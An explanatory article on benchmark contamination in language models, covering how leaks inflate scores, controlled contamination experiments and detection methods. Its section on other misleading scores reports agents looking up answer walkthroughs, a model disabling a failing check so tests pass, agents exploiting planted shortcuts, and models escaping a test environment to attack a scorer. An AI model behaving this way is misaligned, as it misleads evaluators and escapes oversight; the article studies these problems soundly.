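# Benchmark contamination in language models and the case for tests that change at runtime

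## What benchmark contamination is and how it inflates a score

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a grading method, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model is exposed to those questions or tasks, their solutions, or close copies of them, in training or during the test. A model that has seen part of the test can answer that part from memory, and its score then overstates its ability.

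### Benchmarks, training and agents

A benchmark item is a question or task together with a way to grade the answer. The items in GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark, are grade-school math word problems, and a program accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a broader phenomenon, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The problems matter mainly as a small sample of all the problems someone might have written. Success on the sample is evidence of success on the rest, provided the model did not see the sample beforehand.

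Machine learning has traditionally protected this inference by splitting data in two. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the rule that developers may do anything with the training set, while the test set is used to rank the models. The split is hard to maintain for language models because they learn from so much text and in several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores.

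Test items can enter a model's training data at any stage. A web crawler may copy a page that lists a benchmark's questions, and the human-written and synthetic datasets used in later stages may resemble evaluation tasks, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. Outsiders can check Olmo 3 for contamination because its developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for equivalents of the items in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and found some in every training dataset they examined, from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

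Many newer benchmarks test a model as an agent, which works over many steps through tools, code or a screen. The software, data and tools around the agent make up its environment. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the agent has to fix a known bug in the code of a real software library. An item in such a benchmark includes the files, the tools and their starting state as well as the question. A static benchmark uses the same items and starting conditions in every run.

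### The score the model would have had

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who each score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key. The example shows that a score alone is not enough to tell how a student reached it. The students differ in the mark each would have earned without the key.

The same comparison gives contamination a precise meaning. Take the model as its developer trained it, the exposed model, and a second version with the same training except that the test items are absent, the clean model. Then

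score inflation = score of the exposed model − score of the clean model.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the equivalent quantity for a single training example as the model's expected performance on the example over training sets that include it, minus its expected performance over training sets that don't. They average over many training runs because training is partly random, so a single pair of models could differ for reasons unrelated to the example. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, applies the idea to benchmarks, with exposure as the treatment and accuracy as the outcome, as in a medical trial.

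Finding a test item in the training data does not establish how much that item inflated the score. The inflation is zero if the model would have solved the item anyway, or if it learned nothing from one copy among billions of documents.

Outsiders can rarely observe the clean score, because developers usually release one version of a model and keep its training data private. To build a clean version, someone would have to get that data, find every copy of the benchmark items in it, and retrain the model without them. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison directly, but they used small models of about 112 million parameters and needed 400 of them for each dataset. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and judged retraining them on common data infeasible and too expensive.

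Easier ways to estimate inflation have problems. One could compare a model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked items, but as Singh notes, the two groups may also differ in difficulty, format or popularity. One could instead look for older models whose training ended before the benchmark appeared. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks no model was old enough to serve as a clean reference. In a larger set of 69 models, the few clean ones were weak, which made age hard to separate from ability. Researchers who control the training can measure scores with and without contamination. When Singh did this, the inflation was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

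### Which kinds of exposure count

Here is an invented question in the style of GSM8K: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" The answer is 18.

The clearest case of contamination is a web page that prints a benchmark question and its answer word for word, and every definition covers it. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, verbatim in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

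Now suppose the page reads: "A bakery sold a dozen loaves before noon and half that number afterward. Find the total." A search for matching text would miss it, yet a model that has learned this version has learned the item. Chen and colleagues count rewording as contamination but acknowledge that this is debated, because it is hard to tell whether a model that succeeds after seeing a reworded item is recalling or reasoning. Angulo and colleagues decide by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase of the item, so they class paraphrases with verbatim copies.

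One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution uses a stack. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job by recursion, with different variable names. Any programmer could have written that function without having heard of MBPP, and keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept it out of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues still treat it as a duplicate, because they count a training example as a duplicate whenever learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A researcher's definition of a duplicate determines what the clean model may train on, and so how large the measured inflation is.

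A solution can also leak without its question. The number 18 alone would not help a model with the baker question, but a reference summary of a news article or the code that fixes a particular bug would help a great deal. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that provides a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example, which covers the summary and the code. They exclude questions leaked without answers, although they expect such leaks to raise scores somewhat by making the model familiar with the material. Other researchers count these leaks as contamination.

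Agents can find a benchmark's answers while taking the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found examples in its own records. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes one from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system and recover a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 instead downloaded a walkthrough from the web, searched it for text in the format of the string, and submitted what it found. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination. Finding a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during a test is usually called search-time contamination. It can affect even a benchmark newer than the model, because keeping the answers out of the training data does not stop an agent from looking them up.

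This kind of exposure also calls for a different comparison, with the same model's score in a run where it could not reach the answer. An evaluator can often get that score by blocking the source. When Scale AI, an evaluation company, blocked its agents' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background* to the same investigation.

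Definitions of contamination differ on whether practice on similar tasks counts. If a model has trained on ten thousand word problems about shops and loaves, but not on the baker problem itself, Palavalli and colleagues say that this is not contamination, just as a student who works through a textbook has not cheated. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", though they show that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. Angulo and colleagues do count it as a form of contamination, which they call distributional, when familiarity with the pattern lets a model bypass the reasoning that the test was supposed to require. Spiesberger and colleagues add a reason for suspicion, because some of the gains they observed from training on duplicates spread to other items of the same benchmark but mostly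 not to related benchmarks.

Much of this dispute is about what the score is meant to measure. Practice is a legitimate way to improve if GSM8K measures skill at grade-school word problems, but if it measures mathematical reasoning in general, a gain that doesn't extend beyond the benchmark is misleading, however the model achieved it. The counterfactual definition doesn't count practice as contamination, because the clean model keeps all its practice and loses only the test items and their close copies. Practice can still make a score a poor guide to the broader ability, but removing leaked items would not fix that.

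### How much a leak adds

A simple formula shows what determines the size of the inflation. Let *a* be the model's ability, meaning the share of items it would solve without any exposure. Let *c* be the share of items that leaked, and *r* the recall rate: the share of leaked items that the model gets right from memory among those it would otherwise fail. On the unleaked items the model scores *a*. On the leaked items it scores *a* plus a further (1 − *a*)*r*, the failures that memory rescues. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

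expected score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *c*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*] = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)*r*.

On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a model with *a* = 0.60, *c* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.80 would solve 600 items unaided. It would have failed 80 of the 200 leaked items, but it answers 64 of those 80 from memory, which raises its score from 60% to 66.4%. A clean model that solves 64% of the items is better by four points but ranks 2.4 points below the exposed model.

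With *a* = 0.90 and the same leak, the model would have failed only 20 of the leaked items, and it now answers 16 of those correctly from memory. Its score rises from 90% to 91.6%, a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 6.4 for the weaker model. The gain is smaller because a stronger model has fewer failures to correct. The proportion of failures that disappear, *c* times *r*, is 16% in both cases. Even a small gain can change the ranking when the best models score within a point or two of one another. A clean model that scores 91% would rank below this one, which would have scored 90% without the leak.

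The formula assumes that leaked items are of average difficulty. Suppose instead that they are easier, and that the 60% model would have solved 80% of them unaided. Memorization can then correct only the 40 items it would have failed, and corrects 32 of them, so the model scores 63.2%, still below the clean model's 64%. There is reason to expect leaked items to be easier. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests, plausibly, that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo 3's data. The recall rate also varies with difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, the hardest examples showed little memorization because even the models trained on them could not learn them well.

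The formula also assumes that exposure has no effect on the unleaked items. If the gains spread to those items, the formula understates the inflation instead of overstating it.

The overtaking example also depends on one model having seen the items and the other not. If both had the same leak and the same recall rate, the 60% model would score 66.4% and the 64% model 69.8%. The gap would narrow from 4 points to about 3.4, but the order would stay the same. Xiao and Cheng present evidence that this situation is more common. They ranked 47 publicly released models on the original items of four benchmarks and again on paraphrased versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This check would miss contamination in a model that remembers an item well enough to recognize its paraphrase, so they repeated it with newly written items and got a correlation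 of 0.972. The models come from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models. Still, it suggests that contamination distorts absolute scores more often than rankings.

### Other reasons a score can mislead

A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the top. The scores may be accurate, but they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Because contamination also raises scores, a saturated benchmark can look like a contaminated one. The difference is whether a model's score would fall if it were trained without the benchmark's items. A model that can solve nearly every item unaided would score the same.

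Faulty grading accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, whether or not the model's training data was contaminated. An exact-match program with "18" as its reference may reject "eighteen". In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 21.1% required an output format that can itself be difficult to produce. Agents are harder to grade because a task may have solutions that its designer did not foresee. The AI developer Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

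Some models exploit the grader, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In one of CAISI's records, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail. It disabled the check instead, so the tests passed but the bug remained. Angulo and colleagues separate this from contamination by asking whether the model gained information about the answer or changed what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. An agent can also inflate its score by using shortcuts in the data, even if it has never seen the task. For *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) generated new prediction tasks and planted shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Their automated judges found that agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs.

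Even after an investigation, it can be hard to tell whether a model obtained a benchmark's answers or attacked its scorer. In July 2026, models being tested on a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. Angulo and colleagues recount that the operator first reported that the break-in had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer.

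## What happens when test items are added to training data on purpose

Researchers who train a model themselves can measure score inflation directly. They add a randomly chosen set of benchmark questions, with answers, to the training data and leave the rest out. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally hard, so the gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of exposure. This only works if training on the added questions does not also help the model answer the others.

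### One training run with 17,000 leaked questions

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, applied this design to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because pre-training is expensive, they ran ten separate experiments in a single run. The contamination experiment used questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. They inserted 8,000 questions 4 times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times, spreading the copies evenly over the run. They left out a further 10,000 questions. The contamination experiment made up 106 million of the 210 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, or about 0.05%.

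The gain grew with the number of repetitions. The model scored about 1 percentage point higher on questions that appeared 4 times in its training data than on the held-out questions, and 19 points higher on questions that appeared 144 times.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also checked whether the leak had affected the held-out questions, using a second model with the same starting parameters and the same data apart from the experiments. It scored 55.51% on those questions, against 55.15% for the exposed model, so there was no sign of a spillover. This is probably partly because near-duplicates had already been filtered out of the question set. In a separate test with whole benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

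Another group of questions appeared only early in the run, between 30 and 60 billion tokens, and about 150 billion tokens of training followed. Researchers often measure the length of training against the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 model, which recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That is 30 billion tokens for this model, and the full run was seven times as long. By the end of the run, the advantage on questions repeated 12 or 36 times was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but some advantage remained at 144 repetitions and, oddly, at 4. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly to begin with. If so, the 1-point gain in the main experiment also deserves some caution.

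### How repetition, model size and later data interact

The experiment replicates earlier work by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, who trained models of four sizes at the Chinchilla ratio. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
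| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Adding four copies of each test item to the training data raised the score of the largest of these models by 15.6 points, but raised the score of the similar-sized model in *Train Once, Answer All* by only about 1 point. The most likely explanation is that the later model trained on seven times as much text per parameter, though the two studies also differ in architecture and question format.

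Bordt and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training data separately. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of each test item raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the largest. When they held model size at 124 million parameters and added training text, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

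The gain shrinks because models forget the test questions. In one run, the questions appeared only during the 124-million-parameter model's second Chinchilla unit of training. After one more unit, the model still did better on all of them, but after five more it had no advantage left, even on questions that had appeared 144 times. Complete forgetting required new text. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model stopped forgetting before its advantage was gone.

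They then inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of a larger model, OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is a common training technique called weight decay. At each training step, it multiplies every parameter by 1 − *γλ*, where *γ* is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step, and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. This also shrinks what earlier steps contributed to the parameters, so after *T* steps at a constant learning rate, a fraction (1 − *γλ*)^*T* of a step's contribution is left. With *γ* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, 1% is left after roughly 150,000 steps.

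In their small model, forgetting was faster than this at all four decay settings they tried. They used the formula to estimate forgetting in runs too large to repeat, and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. Early data can still affect a model indirectly by changing how it learns from later data.

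A single copy of a test item seen early in a long training run probably adds almost nothing. Even at the Chinchilla ratio, Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy has an effect of no more than about 3 points. In preliminary runs, they saw differences of one or two points, within the margin of error.

Many real leaks are more harmful than that. Developers usually shuffle pre-training data, so a benchmark that appears on many websites will turn up throughout the run. Copies spread evenly through training left a larger advantage than copies concentrated at the beginning or the end. Leaks during fine-tuning are also followed by much less new text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that mixing three copies of six benchmarks into the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Fine-tuning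 on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%, so cheating took less training but produced a lower score. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French models, also reports a substantial effect from leaking whole test sets late in training.

The main pattern holds in larger models trained from scratch. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They trained versions with and without inserted test items, which appeared up to 256 times. Models memorized inserted text less well when the rest of the training data was larger. In six more 1-billion-parameter models, the text was inserted at different stages of training, and memorization faded without continued exposure.

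### Memorizing an answer and using it

A model can memorize an answer without using it in the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorization and exploitation separately in BERT, an older model that learns by filling in hidden words. They mixed labeled movie-review sentences into its pre-training text, then fine-tuned it to classify such sentences. They measured memorization before fine-tuning, as how much better the model filled in the hidden label for sentences it had seen than for unseen ones. They measured exploitation after fine-tuning, as the same gap on the classification task.

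With 200 copies of each sentence, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, they fell to 15 points and less than 1 point. An investigator who found that the second model had memorized its test set would therefore have learned almost nothing about its score.

Magar and Schwartz also found that early exposure led to the most exploitation, up to 17 points, and late exposure to none, which seems to contradict the work on forgetting. One reason is that their learning rate fell during training, so later examples changed the model less. When they kept the rate constant, late exposure had an effect again. Their corpus was also tiny by current standards, at 60 million tokens, so little forgetting could occur.

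Models that have to write out a solution can also memorize test items without exploiting them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. With a single copy, almost all of the models predicted the reference solutions better than clean training of any length was estimated to allow. Yet models trained on 10 copies or fewer solved hardly any more problems than clean models, and scores jumped only at around 100 copies.

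Length is a large part of the reason. A model that only faintly remembers a multiple-choice question may still pick the right option, but a written solution has to stay correct from start to finish. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token of a memorized solution, it has only a 13% chance of reproducing 200 tokens without an error. Random sampling makes errors more likely. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 40.

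Testing a model straight after pre-training can also miss score inflation that appears later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), adding five copies of a test set to the training data made no consistent difference to scores until fine-tuning or reinforcement learning widened the gap between contaminated and clean models.

### Training on paraphrases and translations

Developers commonly try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that matches a test item. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments for GPT-3 and shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested whether such filters are enough. They had a language model reword each test question and try again whenever a filter still caught the result. In one GSM8K problem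 about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", and all the numbers stayed the same.

Training on the reworded questions raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. A coding version of the model went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, above GPT-4's 67.0%. Training on translated items also raised scores, to 80.9% on MMLU with questions and options in Chinese, and to 48.2% on HumanEval with solutions in the programming language C. As with the reworded baker question, a model can learn an item from a version that a text filter would miss.

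Accidental leaks would usually have a smaller effect than these figures show. The models tested on MMLU, for example, went through the reworded test set 16 times. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of contamination. From their search of Olmo 3's data, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate the substance of any given MBPP item. To apply that rate to MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, they mixed four reworked versions of each of 125 problems into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on those problems than models fine-tuned on clean data alone. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR problems that had not leaked, although for Olmo 3 this was partly because the clean model got worse during fine-tuning.

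Standard filters would have caught few such duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data, no single method removed more than 6.5%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The gain on unleaked problems is a problem for any experiment that uses held-out questions as its clean baseline. In another test, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half. Comparing the two halves would put the inflation at 0.6 points, while comparing the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning gives a gain of about 21 points. Some of that gain may be real skill learned from the worked solutions. On MBPP, however,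 exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the leaked half and only 2.4 on the rest, so researchers have to check for spillover on each benchmark.

Schaeffer and colleagues got the opposite result. When they reworded the MATH problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, their contaminated models solved almost none of them. But they trained on the originals and tested on the rewordings, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues did, and their models were far smaller and could hardly do any mathematics without the leak. Bordt and colleagues used only exact copies because they thought their own models might be too weak to benefit from related text, which would make the experiment understate the effect on realistic models. So even if rewording a benchmark stops a small model from benefiting from memorized problems, it may not stop a large one.

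### What the experiments leave open about frontier models

All of these experiments are much smaller than the training run of a frontier model. The Hubble models have at most 8 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3, already an old model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether contamination would have a larger or smaller effect at frontier scale, because larger models gain more from each copy of a test item, but more training data dilutes the copies. Bordt and colleagues found no clear trend when they increased model size and training data together.

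Frontier models do not necessarily train for long enough to forget every test item they have seen. The small model forgot them completely only after training on further fresh text equal to five times its Chinchilla amount. Fifteen trillion tokens is more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for a model with 70 billion parameters, but less than twice that amount for one with 405 billion.

Outsiders also do not know how many copies of a benchmark a frontier model was trained on, at what stage of training, or in how many rewordings. Developers now often use language models to rewrite training text on a large scale, which could produce many paraphrases of any test item in that text. Most of the experiments used multiple-choice questions or short problems, and none included a leaked solution to a long agent task.

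Developers could measure some of this themselves. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that they deliberately insert a few test items at known rates. Those items show what a memorized answer looks like in that particular model, and so help to estimate the probability *p* that any other item leaked. A second predictor estimates the probability *q* that the model would have solved the item without a leak. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item's corrected score is

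*pq* + (1 − *p*)*y*.

A correct answer with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4 would count as 0.46 instead of 1. Dropping the suspicious items would be simpler, but if the hard items are the ones that leaked, the remaining test would be easier.

In simulations with the Hubble models, ten inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple estimate of *p*. The estimate was nearly perfect for items that appeared 64 or 256 times in the training data, but little better than guessing for items that appeared once. Inserting items seems to have little downside for the developer. The ten experiments in *Train Once, Answer All* altered 1.8% of the training data and barely changed the model's general performance.

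## How contamination is detected and where detection fails

People who did not train a model cannot plant test items in its training data, so they have to look for signs of a leak afterwards. The evidence they can examine depends on their access. A few developers publish their training data. Others release the model itself, so anyone can compute the probability it assigns to each token of a text. Many companies offer only an interface that returns answers.

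Most studies report a detector's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen leaked item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is available, the simplest way to detect contamination is to search it for text that matches the benchmark. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 by looking for matching runs of 13 words. For PaLM, a 2022 model, Google counted a benchmark item as leaked if 70% of its eight-word runs appeared in the training data, according to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023).

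Changing a single word can defeat such rules. The 23-word baker question from earlier contains eleven runs of 13 words. Changing "half as many" to "half that many" replaces the eleventh word, which belongs to all eleven runs, so the 13-word rule finds no match. It also breaks half of the eight-word runs, which puts the question below Google's threshold.

Text matching also raises false alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different group theory questions that match just because they have the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

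A looser search turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning, then looks for training examples with similar vectors. The similarity threshold is hard to choose because a strict one misses paraphrases and a loose one flags ordinary questions on the same subject. Yang and colleagues therefore used the vectors only to make a shortlist, then used GPT-4 to judge whether each candidate was a rewording of the test item. This caught more paraphrases with fewer false alarms, but the shortlist may miss translated items unless the model that produces the vectors is multilingual.

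*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that reworded benchmark questions can also get into training data by accident, for instance when people discuss a question online in their own words.

### Measuring the model's confidence

If the training data is secret but the token probabilities are available, an investigator can check whether the model finds a text suspiciously unsurprising. Shi and colleagues' method, Min-K% Prob, assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable *k*% of tokens:

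Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over those tokens and *E* is their number. Take a text of ten tokens with *k* = 20, so that only two tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.05)/2 = −3.45. If it had seen the text and gave its two least probable tokens 0.30 and 0.40, the score would be −1.06. The method ignores the other eight tokens because any model can predict most of them.

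Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events, treating old articles as seen text and those created after the start of 2023 as unseen. The average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 when using the average probability of all tokens. When they planted benchmark items in the data used to further train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the AUC reached 0.86. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the AUC on BoolQ, one of the planted benchmarks, from 0.91 to 0.64.

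Later results are weaker. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% of 0.56 to 0.62 across five models, depending on the length of the text, and 0.53 to 0.58 when the text is a paraphrase. Text can also score high because it is easy to predict. Most models would assign a high probability to "Twelve loaves in the morning", whether or not they had seen the question.

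*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself. Its method, CoDeC, measures the model's confidence on a benchmark item as the average log-probability of the item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. If the benchmark is new to the model, confidence usually rises because the extra item provides an example of the style and format. If the model has already learned the benchmark, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall, so confidence may fall. The benchmark's score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls.

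CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999 on 13 models with known training data, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. These figures are for ranking whole datasets, which is easier than judging single items because errors on individual items average out.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) did this for GSM8K. The reference model, Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than the benchmark, scored 1.3%, while Qwen3-4B scored 28.2% and Falcon3-3B-Instruct 78.1%. All three scores are below 80%, but Qwen's and Falcon's are far above Pythia's.

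A high CoDeC score does not prove that the benchmark itself leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on some MMLU questions, the score also rose sharply for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish a leak from heavy training on very similar material, which the counterfactual definition does not count as contamination.

Many commercial models provide few or no token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted CoDeC's idea to these models. They ask the model for its most likely next token at 16 positions in a text, with and without related texts placed before it, and count how often the added context changes whether the prediction is correct. On 11 models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961 and far above Min-K%'s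 0.599. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so some of the separation may come from differences between old and new text. Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

Other methods use only the model's output. An investigator can cut a question short and see whether the model completes it word for word, or sample many answers to one question and check whether they are nearly identical. The second method, called CDD, works only if the model has memorized the text verbatim. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on small models fine-tuned on known leaks and found that it did no better than chance in most conditions, including some where simpler probability-based methods detected the leak.

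### Testing the order of a whole benchmark

None of these methods has a guaranteed false alarm rate. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that does. The test needs the model's token probabilities and a benchmark whose items are in arbitrary order.

The investigator joins all the items into one long text in their published order and computes its probability under the model. Then they shuffle the items and compute it again, *m* times in all. The p-value is

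(1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, none of them more probable than the published order, this is 1/100, or 0.01.

This is a valid p-value because, if the model was not trained on the benchmark, the published order is just another random order. Each of the 100 orders is then equally likely to receive the highest probability from the model, so the published one ranks first by chance once in 100 times. How easy the items are to predict doesn't matter, because every order contains the same items. A model that trained on the published file, however, may have learned which item follows which.

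With *m* shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues' faster version splits the benchmark into blocks, usually 50, and shuffles within each. A t-test across the blocks then checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to the average shuffle.

Researchers tried the contamination test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model after adding ten test sets to its training data. It detected every set that appeared at least 10 times, with p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or less. It missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies.

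The test can only find copies that keep the published order. It misses paraphrases, and it would also miss items that came one at a time from different web pages or that the developer shuffled before training.

The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order is not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of MMLU's subject files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them. The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model except one. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, any model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

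### Comparing scores on old and new items

Evaluators can also look for inflated scores without examining the training data. If a model does much better on the published items than on new ones meant to be equivalent, it has probably seen the published ones. But the new items may be harder, so a drop in score alone is not enough to show contamination.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) use reference models in *ConStat* to correct for differences in difficulty. They run 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a new version, then fit a curve that predicts the original score from the new one. In their illustration, a suspect model scores 60% on the new version. The curve predicts a score of 37% on the original, but the model gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. They resample both the items and the reference models to compute a p-value.

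The choice of new version determines what the test can detect. Paraphrases of the original items reveal a model that memorized the exact wording. New items of the same kind also reveal a model that learned the content of the original questions, regardless of wording. A different benchmark of the same skill can reveal gains that do not extend beyond the original benchmark, but Dekoninck and colleagues advise caution because small differences between benchmarks can also affect scores.

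Researchers tested the ConStat detection method by fine-tuning two small models in many different ways on leaked or reworded items. ConStat detected 89% of the models that had memorized exact wording and 98% of those that had learned specific items. The best rival method detected 85% and 71%, even though the researchers had tuned the rivals' thresholds on items known to be clean, which a real investigator would not have.

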